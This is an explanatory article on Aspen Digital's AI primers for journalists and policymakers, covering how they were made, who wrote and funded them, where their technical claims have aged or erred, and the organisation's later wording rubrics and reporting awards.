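# Aspen Digital's AI primers and explainers for policymakers and journalists

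## How the primers came to be made, 2022 to June 2023

Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's program on technology and information, publishes free, plain-language primers on artificial intelligence (AI) for people who report on the technology or make rules for it but don't have an engineer's training. It published the first three together in June 2023, for journalists: *AI 101*, *Intro to Generative AI* and *Finding Experts in AI*. It added a guide to benchmarks, the standardized tests used to compare AI systems, in December 2025 and a handbook of legal definitions of AI in early 2026. Those two are aimed more directly at policymakers.

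Guides like these have most of their effect indirectly, because a reporter who misunderstands what a chatbot can do passes the misunderstanding on to readers, some of whom draft laws. The Aspen Institute (2023) made roughly this argument when it announced the primers, saying that the public and policymakers both pay attention to how journalists talk about an issue, so news publishers need the means to cover AI accurately.

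Some of the older software that people call AI runs on rules that programmers wrote. A poster in the PDF edition of Aspen Digital's first primer, *A.I. 101* (2023), lists IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and the ghosts in Pac-Man as examples. In machine learning, developers have a computer find patterns in data instead of writing every rule by hand. They call this process training. It produces a model, which they then apply to new data. Eleanor Tursman, one of the primers' makers, has explained the difference using a lesson plan as an example. In the older kind of program, a person writes the rule that a student who scores above 80% on a quiz moves up a level. In the newer kind, the software picks the student's next question using patterns in the answers of many other students who got the same question wrong.

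Generative AI is the branch of machine learning that produces new text, images, sound, video or code. It reached a mass audience with ChatGPT, a chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022.

### The institute and its technology program

The Aspen Institute is a nonprofit founded in 1949, with headquarters in Washington and a campus in Aspen, Colorado. It works largely by bringing people together to talk. Its new president is Ángel Cabrera, whose term was set to begin on November 1, 2026 (Aspen Institute, 2026).

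Aspen Digital is much younger. In December 2019 the Aspen Institute (2019) announced that it was combining its three main policy programs on media and technology and had chosen Vivian Schiller, a longtime news executive, to lead them. Schiller started in January 2020. The program describes itself as nonpartisan. By 2023 it regularly briefed reporters on subjects they found hard, such as cybersecurity, elections and climate change, so AI was a natural addition.

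### Before and after ChatGPT

Most public information about how the team worked comes from a single interview with Tursman and their colleague B Cavello, Siegel Family Endowment's *Raising the Bar on AI Reporting*. A shorter version on the program's own site, Aspen Digital's *Raising the Bar on AI Reporting* (2023), is dated August 9, 2023, about seven weeks after the launch. Siegel Family Endowment is a foundation that helped pay for the primers, so the makers were giving their own account in a friendly setting. Still, the account is specific and includes some criticism that they could have left out.

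Cavello had joined Aspen Digital with the idea of turning complicated technologies into short resources for different audiences, and the team was already working on AI, so the project did not begin as a response to ChatGPT. Tursman was collecting existing guides. A few were for journalists and many more were general introductions. Tursman found that a lot of them used jargon that looks like ordinary English. For example, they used the phrase "trained the AI" without explaining what training involved, although the word covers several different technical methods.

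In the winter of 2022 to 2023, a large number of articles appeared about ChatGPT and image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Tursman and colleagues thought many of them were misleading about what the tools could do and what might follow from their release. In response, the team, which had been interviewing reporters one at a time, added group conversations between reporters and AI experts. The surge in coverage is probably also why generative AI got its own primer, though neither Tursman nor Cavello said so.

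Cavello's short explanation for the primers was that journalists had asked for them. Editors kept assigning AI stories to reporters who could not find sources they could both trust and understand. Tursman gave more weight to the bad coverage the team was seeing. The two explanations are broadly compatible, and the team could use the interviews to check them.

### What reporters told the team

For the first interviews, the team looked for journalists outside the technology beat who had never written a story about AI. They covered subjects as different as healthcare and real estate, and ranged from senior editors to recent journalism school graduates. The team asked whether and how AI was showing up in their work, how their newsrooms were handling it, what they wished they knew, and where they went for reliable information. Several said they would turn down an AI story because the subject was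 too intimidating.

That finding is useful for anyone writing a primer, because a team that listened only to journalists who asked for guides would have missed the reporters who avoid the subject. By then, AI was coming up in entertainment, health and labor coverage, where such reporters work.

The group conversations took place over two dinners, attended by 13 AI experts and representatives from 28 publications. Some of the journalists came from large international news organizations and others from local city papers, and Cavello recalled both groups wondering how to talk about AI in their own setting. This seems a reasonable amount of research into what readers of a primer might need. It is a weaker basis for claims about the press in general, because the team recruited partly through its existing contacts, including Schiller's wide network in the news business, and Cavello gave no count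 of the individual interviews.

The reporters wanted terms defined in the text rather than in a glossary at the back, so that they could copy a term and its explanation together. They also wanted signposts to help them find the part they needed quickly. They told the team bluntly which parts were not useful and which were too long.

The finished text reflects both main requests. The first sentence in Aspen Digital's *AI 101* (2023) to mention machine learning defines it as a set of computer processes for finding unintuitive patterns in data. The headings are mostly questions a beginner would ask, and the contents page of the PDF edition gives one-line answers to most of them. A reporter in a hurry can learn from that page alone that "the algorithm" means different things at different stages of building and using an AI system.

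The format also came out of the interviews. Reporters told the team that when they need to learn about a new topic, they go first to other reporters. Holding more dinners would have reached a limited number of them because, as Cavello put it, "you can only fit so many journalists in a room." A web page that one reporter could send to another would reach people who had never been to an Aspen event.

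Much of what worried people about AI in 2023, such as job losses, was a forecast or had not yet happened at scale, but news reporters mostly write about things that have happened. The team found no neat solution, and settled on giving documented examples where it had them, with hints about where to look for others as they emerged.

The sharpest criticism Cavello reported came from a very senior journalist, who challenged the team to check whether the articles linked in the primers came from a range of publications and whether women and people of color had written them. Cavello called this constructive and said the team had made a concerted effort to widen its sources, but conceded that some sections still fell short. The worst was the section on intellectual property, and Cavello asked readers to send better material for it.

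A similar worry about narrow sourcing led to the third primer. Tursman complained that many of the "experts" in AI stories were company spokespeople who fed the hype, knowingly or not. Reporters also tended to call experts they had seen interviewed elsewhere, until the same five men were giving all the interviews. Aspen Digital's *Finding Experts in AI* (2023) is an attempt to break that habit by listing common jobs in the field, directories of experts from nonprofits and computing organizations, and the major AI conferences. Tursman had not seen a list of conferences like this in other primers.

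### The people who did the work

Aspen Digital credits *AI 101* to Tursman, Cavello and Tom Latkowski. Tursman and Cavello had both worked in Congress, which partly explains why a project for journalists later turned toward legislators. Their biographies appear at the end of the 2026 handbook, *Defining Technologies of Our Time: Artificial Intelligence*, which they edited with the lawyer Nicholas P. Garcia. Garcia and Tursman wrote its introductory chapters.

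Tursman is a computer scientist with a master's degree from Brown University, where they researched 3D imagery of the human face and ways to detect deepfakes. As a fellow of TechCongress, a program that places technologists in congressional offices, they then advised Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on subjects including AI, algorithmic bias and data privacy. Tursman was also a research fellow of Siegel Family Endowment from 2022 to 2024.

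Cavello, the director of emerging technologies, had led product development and community at Exploding Kittens, a games company, and worked on IBM's Watson AI business and at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition focused on responsible uses of AI. They had also advised Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, on privacy, internet governance and algorithmic accountability, or who answers for decisions that people make with software.

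Latkowski's part is harder to date. In Aspen Digital's *Better Reporting on AI*, an essay introducing an award for the best AI reporting of 2023, Latkowski described working at Aspen Digital as a Google Public Policy Fellow "since September", three months after the primers came out. Aspen Digital has revised *AI 101* since the launch, and the current web page links to the benchmark guide, so Latkowski most likely worked on a later version. Latkowski was then a public policy student at Georgetown University with a background in applied mathematics, and had interned at the White House Domestic Policy Council and for Senator Dianne Feinstein. According to the Aspen Institute's *Tom Latkowski*, the fellowship led to a staff job on Aspen Digital's AI and democracy team.

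Schiller, the executive director throughout this period, had been president of NPR, the American public radio network, global head of news partnerships at Twitter and general manager of the *New York Times* website. Schiller has since left and, according to the MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *Vivian Schiller*, is now chief executive of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, another of the primers' funders. In autumn 2026 Aspen Digital appointed Konstanze Frischen as acting executive director. Frischen began as a business journalist in Germany and Britain and later ran the technology work of Ashoka, an organization that backs social entrepreneurs, according to Aspen Digital's *Konstanze Frischen*. Aspen Digital's *Our Team* shows that Cavello is still there, as is Tursman, now senior researcher. Latkowski is no longer listed.

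### Money, license and audience

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Siegel Family Endowment and the Knight Foundation, which has long supported journalism, paid for the 2023 primers. Aspen Digital names all three in the primers. Readers may reasonably want to know about these ties and about a fellowship that carries the name of Google, which sells AI products. These ties are not evidence that a funder or company shaped the text, and the public accounts of the project describe no such involvement.

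Aspen Digital published *AI 101* under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy and adapt the text for noncommercial purposes if they give credit. This is generous to teachers and nonprofit newsrooms. It is a little restrictive for the reporters who wanted to copy definitions straight into their stories, because most newspapers are businesses. Quoting a sentence with credit would rarely cause trouble, but a commercial paper would need permission to reprint whole sections. The 2026 handbook's license has no noncommercial condition.

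The stated audience has shifted. An earlier introduction on the Aspen Institute site presented *AI 101* as a guide primarily for journalists, which its makers hoped would be useful to others. In the current version, Aspen Digital says the primer is valuable to "anyone communicating about AI", but gives no evidence for this. The home page of the wider series, *Emerging Tech Primers*, includes policymakers, social scientists and the communities that new technologies affect among the intended readers. In June 2023, though, Aspen Digital expected to reach policymakers through the press.

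### Four signs of success

In the Siegel interview Cavello named four things that would show the primers were working:

1. People would share the primers back. When Aspen Digital asked them where they go for information, they would name the primers among their sources.
2. The primers' language would turn up in news reports. In particular, reporters would use less personifying language, meaning wording that gives software human thoughts or responsibility.
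3. Journalists would respond with questions and public argument. Cavello said they would love to see an indignant Twitter thread about something important that the primers had left out.
4. Other people would make their own versions, built around the needs of journalists or of some other group.

Cavello deserves credit for saying this in public so early, when it was possible to be wrong. But Cavello attached no numbers or deadlines to the signs, and some are easier than others for an outsider to check. Anyone can look up other organizations' adaptations, but outsiders have little way to know what people recommend when someone at Aspen Digital asks them. The sign about language is the most ambitious and the hardest to credit to anyone, because others besides Aspen Digital were urging reporters to stop describing software as a person. *AI 101* itself links to a Princeton University website's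 checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism.

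## What the 2023 primers say about AI, and how it has held up

The contents page of *AI 101* describes "artificial intelligence" as both an umbrella term and a marketing slogan. People have historically used the term for many technologies meant to imitate human intelligence, and more recently for machine learning alone. Tursman, Cavello and Latkowski use it in the narrower sense, to mean machine-learning technologies "designed to automate specific tasks".

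### The basics in *AI 101*

Aspen Digital illustrates machine learning as pattern recognition with a model that developers train on news articles and then use to predict the next word in a sentence someone is typing. This fairly describes the model underneath ChatGPT, but it leaves out the later rounds of training, in which developers use sample answers and people's ratings to turn a next-word predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. A reader who doesn't know about that step could think a chatbot is just a bigger version of a phone's autocomplete.

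The passage on "the algorithm" is better. People use the word for the process of creating a model, as when someone feeds Facebook photos into a machine-learning algorithm to build a facial recognition system. They also use it for the finished model, as when they complain that the YouTube algorithm favors short videos. A reporter who writes that an algorithm is biased should know which meaning a source intends, because the people to call for comment may be different.

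The poster with Deep Blue and the Pac-Man ghosts also divides data-based systems by whether people have labeled the examples. The chart puts Apple's FaceID, which matches faces, under labeled data and Spotify's grouping of songs into genres under unlabeled data, with ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E and the Go-playing program AlphaGo in between. According to a note beside the chart, developers may combine rules and data in new ways. AlphaGo already combined them, using trained models to guide a search through possible moves much like Deep Blue's search in chess. The chart is still a good correction to the idea that AI is one thing.

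Aspen Digital says of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that "No such capabilities currently exist", but *AI 101* describes AGI in two different ways. Near the start, AGI means technologies that could independently learn new capabilities. Later it means a tool with human-level or better intelligence in all domains, which is a far more demanding standard. Aspen Digital also says that people may never agree on a test for AGI until they agree on what intelligence is, and notes that researchers have already rejected chess, making a cup of coffee and the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

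That last point has held up better than the flat denial. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. By September 2026, OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, were openly talking about its arrival. The denial may still be right under the all-domains definition, but it is at least debatable under OpenAI's looser one. The primer would be more useful if it dated the denial and gave a single definition of AGI.

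### The mistake about "accuracy"

The discussion of data is probably the most useful part of *AI 101*, but it also contains the clearest technical mistake. *AI 101* gives the example of a system for labeling dogs in photographs, which might not work reliably on dogs in a park if developers trained it only on dogs in homes. It rightly warns readers not to mistake a model's accuracy for a measure of how well the model represents reality, but wrongly adds that accuracy is "only a measure" of how well a system represents its training data.

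Engineers normally measure it differently. Google's *Datasets*, part of a course for programmers, explains that they split their examples before training, then train the model on one part and test it on the other. Many teams hold back a third part to check changes during development, because a test set "wears out" if developers keep adjusting the model to do well on it.

Suppose a team has 10,000 photos taken in homes, half of them with a dog. It trains a model on 8,000 and holds back 2,000. Later it collects 1,000 photos from parks, again half with a dog. The results, invented for illustration, might look like this:

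| Photos | Number | Correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, used in training | 8,000 | 7,920 | 99% |
| Homes, held back | 2,000 | 1,880 | 94% |
| Parks, new setting | 1,000 | 710 | 71% |

Under the definition in *AI 101*, the model's accuracy would be 99%, but a competent engineer would report 94%. Engineers test models on held-back photos to detect memorizing. A useless program that stored all 8,000 training photos with their labels and guessed on any new photo would score 100% on the training photos and about 50% on the held-back ones.

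The drop from 94% to 71% shows the makers were right to worry. The held-back photos came from the same homes-only collection, so they share its gaps and its errors. If whoever labeled the collection had tagged every fox as a dog, the model would score points by repeating the mistake. Breaking down the park result might show that the model got 450 of the 500 dogless photos right but found only 260 of the 500 dogs, which would make it close to useless for counting dogs in parks.

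Real drops can be much larger. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, report that a model adapted to African wildlife photos reached 84.77% accuracy on that data and 16.17% on photos from America. The species differ as well as the backgrounds and lighting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scenery. *AI 101* recommends the usual remedy of more data from more varied sources. Santamaria and colleagues instead combined the images with written descriptions of the animals, and report a 30% improvement for one existing model when the location changes.

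Researchers often build both kinds of test. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) includes a wildlife dataset with 129,809 training images from 243 automatic cameras, 8,154 test images from the same cameras, and 42,791 images from 48 other cameras. Its main finding is that accuracy in the familiar setting correlates strongly with accuracy in the new one across many models and datasets. So a score on held-back data can help a buyer choose between two systems even when both will do worse in the field.

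The sentence about accuracy in *AI 101* happens to be true in one situation, when test examples duplicate training examples. Google describes a spam filter that scores 99% on both its training and its test emails because many test emails are copies of training emails. A reporter who knows about this problem can ask a company where its test examples came from and how they differ from the cases customers will bring, but one who believes that accuracy only describes training data would probably skip the question. *AI 101* could fix the sentence by saying that accuracy usually measures how well a system does on new examples *similar to* its training data. Aspen Digital's *Benchmarks 101* (2025) comes closer by distinguishing performance "in the lab" from performance "in the wild".

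### *Intro to Generative AI* and its seven issues

The companion primer, Aspen Digital's *Intro to Generative AI* (2023), starts by distinguishing generative systems from classification systems such as spam filters and tumor detectors. It then lists seven capabilities by input and output, from text-to-image (Midjourney, DALL-E) to text-to-text (GitHub Copilot, which writes code, and Google's chatbot Bard). Aspen Digital expected three uses to grow: highly personalized content, such as an advertisement with the viewer's own face in it; software built by people who can't program; and more convincing augmented reality. It correctly predicted the growth in software built by non-programmers, and also warned that this could lower programmers' pay and make their work more tedious.

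Most of the primer consists of seven issues, nearly all with linked articles.

| Issue | Main concern | Example in the primer |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Small groups can produce convincing disinformation at scale | People may trust deepfake faces more than real ones |
| Inflated claims | Sellers benefit when buyers overrate their products | The news site CNET published AI-written articles full of errors |
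| Intellectual property | Developers copy work from the web, often without asking | A class action against Microsoft over code used to train Copilot |
| Work | Tools may cut jobs, lower pay or change tasks | AI was a sticking point in Hollywood labor talks |
| Environment | Data centers use electricity and water | A ChatGPT query needs five to nine times the electricity of a Google search |
| Discrimination | Tools built on unfiltered web data reflect its biases | The Lensa app sexualized women and lightened people of color in its portraits |
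| Feedback loops | Future models will train on today's generated content | No linked article |

Two of the primer's examples contain small errors that a reporter could copy into a story. Aspen Digital says that CNET used ChatGPT, but CNET's editor had said in January 2023 that the tool was an in-house one, not ChatGPT. Aspen Digital also lists Google's MusicLM among applications available to businesses and consumers, but says in the section on intellectual property that Google won't release its text-to-music generator. That generator was MusicLM, which Google had opened to public testers in May 2023.

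The primer's text has changed since its launch in June 2023. An earlier Aspen Institute page for it mentions six issues. The PDF links to articles from July and August 2023, and to one on the tentative deal Hollywood writers reached that September. The environment may be the added issue, since two of the four articles linked under it date from that summer.

Aspen Digital seems to have made no substantial revisions after that. It later added links to *Benchmarks 101* to the web versions of both primers, but in August 2026 it still listed Bard, a name Google dropped in early 2024, used GPT-3 as its example of a biased language model and told readers that "these are the early days". The copyright line is dated 2023 and *AI 101* is dated June 2023, but *Intro to Generative AI* has no warning that its list of what exists "today" is three years old.

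### Present harms and missing risks

Both primers focus on harms that people could document in 2023 and on the humans behind them. In *AI 101*, Aspen Digital stresses that people choose which systems to build, select the data, decide what counts as good performance and use the result, "even if they abdicate responsibility for its impacts". The advice against language that personifies AI follows from this. *Intro to Generative AI* also treats sales talk generally with suspicion, and even the animation that makes ChatGPT appear to type.

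Neither primer discusses loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or catastrophic risks such as AI helping someone build biological weapons. The closest they come is a line on malware and phishing.

Tursman's reason, given in the interview with Siegel Family Endowment, was that an algorithm doesn't have to be smart to hurt people, and very simple ones were already doing so at scale. Their example was the automated systems that insurers use to deny medical claims in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health program for older people. Tursman was frustrated that so much attention went to the far-off question of machine intelligence. Cavello similarly thought many current harms came from speeding up processes that were already broken.

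Schiller, who did not write the primers, took the same position that October in Aspen Digital's *What Impact Will AI Really Have?* (2023). Schiller says of AGI, "I'm not ready to worry about that yet," because the worry "jumps right over" polluted information, discrimination and lost jobs, which Schiller expected to be huge problems over the next three to five years. Some critics went further and charged, according to Columbia Journalism Review, that industry leaders were hyping the danger of AI to look both powerful and responsible while their products did ordinary social harm. That was a reasonable suspicion for a team worried about hype.

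I don't think these reasons justify leaving the subject out. Reporters have to cover claims in the news whether or not they are true. In May 2023, a month before the primers came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. A reporter assigned that story needed to know what the signatories feared, what evidence they had and who disagreed. The primers explain AGI, which the team also considered remote, so they could have explained extinction risk too. The team also didn't limit itself to documented harms elsewhere, since the section on feedback loops is a prediction and links to no cases.

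Events since then have strengthened the argument. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a letter from AI researchers warning that the world lacks the tools to deliberately pace progress across the leading developers. The signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In September, Axios reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Schiller had put this worry off for three to five years, but people inside the industry were taking it seriously just under three years after Schiller's interview.

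Asking for help slowing down is an odd way to promote a product, though a skeptic can reply that company insiders still gain from making their products sound formidable. A primer could explain that suspicion. Aspen Digital takes up the subject in a 2026 post, *It's not the speed, it's the direction*, which begins with AI company leaders' calls for "pacing", but the primers don't cover it.

### Four claims against newer evidence

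**Tools are specialized.** *Intro to Generative AI* describes the tools on the market as "specialized in scope, not general-purpose 'intelligences'". This was already an overstatement in 2023, when people were using ChatGPT for essays, translation and computer code, and it is now wrong about the leading products. Axios reported major gains by a single model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work. The warning about reliability still holds. The model that did so badly on American wildlife was adapted from CLIP, a general-purpose system for matching images and text, and it still failed in an unfamiliar place.

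Aspen Digital wrote that generative systems "are designed to make content, not to make decisions". This roughly described their purpose in 2023, though people could already use ChatGPT for classification tasks, such as checking whether an email was spam. AI agents have since made the distinction much harder to defend. An agent carries out a task over many steps. The model generates text with instructions for using a tool, such as a command to run on a computer. Other software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then generates the next step. The text generated at each step is content, but it also determines what the agent does next. By July 2026, according to the researchers' statement that Clark reproduced, the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, which involves many decisions about what to try.

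Tursman told Siegel Family Endowment that AI doesn't "make" decisions, because the people who build and use it are the key actors. This holds as a point about accountability, since a company that lets an AI agent approve refunds is responsible for them. But a reader who takes the primer's line as a description of what the software can do will misjudge the products on sale in 2026.

Aspen Digital wrote that **a ChatGPT query uses five to nine times the electricity of a Google search**. It took this from an article on Towards Data Science, a website where practitioners publish their own analyses, and gave no date or other estimates. Later figures are much lower. *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, put a typical query at about 0.3 watt-hours. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) gave 0.24 watt-hours for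 the median text prompt to its Gemini apps. The usual figure for a web search, which Google published in 2009, is also 0.3 watt-hours. By these figures, a short chatbot query and a web search use about the same amount of electricity.

The search figure is old, so I wouldn't put much weight on the new ratio either. The chatbot estimates also leave out training, and they describe short text exchanges. A long document or an hours-long agent task can use many times more, so "per query" is becoming a poor unit. The primer's broader warning has held up better. The primer warned that total use would rise if Google added generative AI to every search, and Google now puts AI-written summaries above many of its results.

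**Training on generated content could degrade later models.** The primers say only that this "could reduce the quality and performance" of future systems. Later research supports that cautious wording. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that quality fell over successive language models when each was trained on text from the one before. Keeping a tenth of the original human text made the decline much milder. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer, Dey and colleagues, 2024) found that models avoided collapse when new generated data was added to the original data instead of replacing it.

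Developers now also train on generated text on purpose. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes how the Chinese company trained smaller models on about 800,000 selected examples, produced largely with its large reasoning model. This made the smaller models considerably better at mathematics and coding. Such training differs from the primer's concern mainly because developers can discard wrong answers first. The primer warned about the unselected material that content farms and disinformation campaigns leave on the web. That risk remains plausible, though it has not stopped the leading models from improving.

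## Advice on wording and its use by journalists, 2023 to 2026

The primers' advice on how to write a sentence about AI should last longer than their lists of products, which aged quickly. Aspen Digital has since built a webinar and two awards around that advice. *AI 101* says that accurate descriptions are about "people who use specific AI tools or capabilities to do tasks", so a writer should name the people, the tool and the task. In one of its model sentences, people are using DALL-E to create art, which has professional illustrators worried. This should replace wording such as "DALL-E created award-winning art".

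The main reason for this advice is accountability. In the interview with Siegel Family Endowment, Cavello's example was the claim that an algorithm fired 500 workers. Managers fired those workers, whether or not they used an algorithm, and the usual wording lets them blame the software.

Take an invented headline, "AI Learns to Spot Students Who Will Drop Out". An editor who followed the advice might revise it like this:

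1. "Learns to spot" makes the software sound like an attentive teacher. What it does is calculate a score, so the first revision is "AI Scores Students on Their Risk of Dropping Out".
2. "AI" could mean almost anything. If the software is a statistical model, the headline can say so: "Statistical Model Scores Students on Their Risk of Dropping Out".
3. "Risk of dropping out" is the seller's description. The model compares students' grades and absences with those of earlier students who left, which gives "Statistical Model Compares Students' Records With Those of Past Dropouts".
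4. There is still nobody in the headline to hold responsible. Adding the people produces "School District Uses Statistical Model to Flag Students Whose Records Resemble Past Dropouts'".

The headline is now thirteen words long instead of nine and has lost most of its appeal, but a parent who reads it knows whom to complain to. The formula requires reporting as well as rewording, because the reporter had to find out what data went into the model before writing the headline.

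### Whom to call

Aspen Digital published *Finding Experts in AI* to counter the habit of quoting company spokespeople and the same five men. Aspen Digital describes five common jobs: researchers, software engineers, data scientists, policy professionals and product managers. It distinguishes researchers who build new capabilities from those who study the effects on people, and warns that policy professionals often have no training in computer science. A reporter who wants to know why a hiring tool rejects older applicants could use these descriptions to work out that the product manager knows what the client asked for, while an outside researcher is more likely to discuss the harm.

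The primer also lists four places that put reporters in touch with experts: SciLine, the Women in AI Ethics directory, and two professional bodies for engineers and computer scientists, the IEEE and the ACM. It then lists eleven conferences, seven of them academic, with labels for topics such as health or robotics. The primer advises reporters to read conference agendas and proceedings, which contain names and often contact details, and to ask for a press pass.

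This is useful, but the list omits the main conferences on language processing, the field behind ChatGPT. More seriously, Aspen Digital doesn't tell reporters to ask who pays an expert, although many researchers who present at the big academic conferences work for AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, are stricter and count the researchers who built a tool as interested parties, along with the company's spokespeople. Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher and senior fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, has complained that reporters who repeat what a model's producers say "end up becoming a PR machine themselves", according to Princeton CITP's *CITP Researcher Sayash Kapoor Has Advice for Journalists Covering AI*.

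### The webinar of December 2023

Aspen Digital held an online event called Talk Better About AI on December 5, 2023. Schiller told the audience that people outside journalism had said they needed the primers too, so the speakers also came from government, education and philanthropy. Aspen Digital has published the full transcript.

The most relevant speaker for newsrooms was Sisi Wei, then editor-in-chief of The Markup, a nonprofit that investigates technology. The Markup had surveyed local newsrooms it worked with about covering AI. On one question, which allowed multiple answers, the most popular answer was that working out how to cover AI "feels important but too hard to tackle". Wei didn't say how many newsrooms responded, but the answer matches what the primers' makers had heard from reporters who turned AI stories down. Wei advised these reporters to keep asking questions, because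 if an expert's explanation makes no sense, the expert either explains badly or doesn't fully understand the subject.

Wei praised the rule against personifying AI and said The Markup had followed the same rule for algorithms since before ChatGPT. Wei also admitted that The Markup sometimes broke the rule in headlines to get clicks, then made clear in the article who was using the software. Many people read only the headline, so they would miss that clarification.

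Alex Kotran, head of the AI Education Project, a nonprofit that writes school lessons about AI, objected to the claim that AI would destroy some jobs but create others that nobody could name yet. Kotran had been hearing this from people in the field since 2015 and called it "a bit of a cop out". Language models could replace a very broad range of skills, Kotran said, and the damage might come as lower pay instead of layoffs. Kotran thought losing even 5 to 10% of software engineering jobs would be a crisis, because hundreds of thousands of students would have to rethink their plans. Kotran expected the danger to come in the next recession, when companies would look for ways to cut staff.

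This is in tension with Latkowski's advice to the same audience about an hour later to avoid projections and describe what AI is doing now. That advice excludes sales talk, but it would also exclude Kotran's warning. Descriptions of what AI is doing now also go out of date quickly. Kotran recalled podcasts from six months earlier that put realistic text-to-video three to five years away, and said new tools for it had come out that week.

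Latkowski also rewrote a bad sentence, "the AI has learned to predict crimes", in several steps, ending with a sentence from The Markup. In the final version, Rutgers University researchers developed risk terrain modeling, which compares crime records with land-use data and picks out patterns that may be triggering crimes. This is much better, though the software is still the subject of the main verb, and the sentence names the tool's developers but not its users. The Markup had named a user in the previous sentence. The longer excerpt in *Introducing the 2023 Reporting on AI Hall of Fame* (Gasti, 2024) begins with the city of Newark, New Jersey, using the tool to find places where aggravated assaults were most likely.

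### The 2023 Hall of Fame

Latkowski's example introduced a competition, the 2023 Reporting on AI Hall of Fame. Reporters had told Aspen Digital that they wanted good examples to copy, so it asked for nonfiction descriptions of AI from that year, of 100 words or fewer. The rubric's four criteria were accessible language, emphasis on human actors, verbs that suit nonliving systems, and a factual account of current capabilities. Under the third, which is the most specific, software may "generate" or "process" but shouldn't "write", "believe" or "understand", except in an obvious simile or inside scare quotes.

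Aspen Digital announced 15 winners in April 2024, chosen from hundreds of entries from over 80 publications. The winners included The Associated Press, Gizmodo and a student newspaper, *The Famuan*. At least six winning entries came from organizations outside the news business: the American Civil Liberties Union, the Federal Trade Commission, Princeton, Duke, the human rights group WITNESS and the education nonprofit Quill.org. The rules allowed blog posts and research reports, so the award is weaker evidence about newsrooms than its name suggests.

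The winning excerpts are also uneven as examples to follow. In the Duke excerpt, ChatGPT can "train" itself on books and articles. The scare quotes satisfy the rule about verbs, but the sentence omits the developers, who do the training.

The winning WITNESS excerpt is about using AI to protect people's identities in images, and warns of biased results and deformed bodies. In its published comments on the winners, Aspen Digital praised the excerpt for implying a human user with the words "the use of", for choosing words such as "generate" and for stressing limits and oversight, but said it would be better if it specified the type of AI tool. The excerpt that Aspen Digital chose as a model of the formula therefore only implied the people involved and did not name the tool. WITNESS probably deserved to win for its judgment about the risks, but a reporter who copied its sentences would not learn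 to write the kind that *AI 101* recommends.

### Whole stories in 2026

A 100-word excerpt can't show whether the reporter called anyone outside the company. Aspen Digital ran the second round with the Online News Association, a professional body for digital journalists. That round fixed this problem because entries were judged as whole pieces or series, produced between April 3, 2025 and March 30, 2026. Aspen Digital also expanded the rubric to nine points.

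| Subject | 2023 rubric | 2026 rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | Emphasize human actors | The same, and be clear about who makes decisions |
| Verbs | Suited to nonliving systems | The same |
| Language | Accessible, with definitions | The same, with care over words that have several meanings |
| Images | Not mentioned | Show how a system works or is used, not science-fiction robots |
| Type of system | Not mentioned | Name it instead of calling everything "AI" |
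| Capabilities | Current ones, apart from marketing claims | Original purpose, strengths and limitations |
| Sources | Not mentioned | Include people outside the technology industry |
| False statements | Not mentioned | Correct them in the piece |
| Data | Not mentioned | Say where it came from, if the piece focuses on data |

Most of the additions concern reporting rather than phrasing. In the rubric's example of a correction, a source claims that a fully automated product poses no privacy problem, and the reporter adds that the company uses human reviewers. Aspen Digital also put "accuracy" on its list of words with several meanings. The definition in *AI 101* would have benefited from the same caution.

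The Online News Association set a prize of $1,500 for each winner. The public description in Online News Association's *Topical Reporting* condenses the rubric to three criteria and doesn't mention verbs at all, so the rule against personifying language may have counted for little in the judging. There were to be four winners, one for each size of newsroom, but a tie made it five. McGregor (2026), in *Congratulations to the Winners of the 2026 Online Journalism Awards*, lists them:

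- Bloomberg News, "Inside the Trillion-Dollar AI Machine" (large newsroom)
- Hearst Connecticut Media Group, "'AI Boyfriends': Teens and Chatbot Relationships" (medium, tied)
- The Verge, "The Invisible Labor of AI" (medium, tied)
- Rest of World, "My Mom and Dr. DeepSeek" (small)
- Kaleidoscope, "Shell Game" (micro)

Rest of World had also won in 2023. Two of the five titles portray a chatbot as a person, one of them in quotation marks, which lends some support to Wei's point about headlines.

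The longer rubric is closer to the checklist that *AI 101* recommends, by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan. They drew it up after analyzing more than 50 stories from five publications, according to their blog, AI Snake Oil. They quote bad sentences from outlets such as *The New York Times* and CNN and explain what is wrong, whereas Aspen Digital offers good sentences to imitate. Only four of their 18 pitfalls concern comparing software with people. The others include hype, reliance on company sources and missing limitations. They also warn against printing a figure such as "90% accuracy" without the conditions of the test. Neither of Aspen Digital's rubrics directly mentions including those conditions.

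The checklist dates from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, and parts of it are now out of date. Kapoor and Narayanan quote a newspaper's prediction that clumsy chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational" as an example of an unjustified claim about the future. They were right that the article gave no evidence for the prediction, which has since come true.

### Whether the wording affects readers

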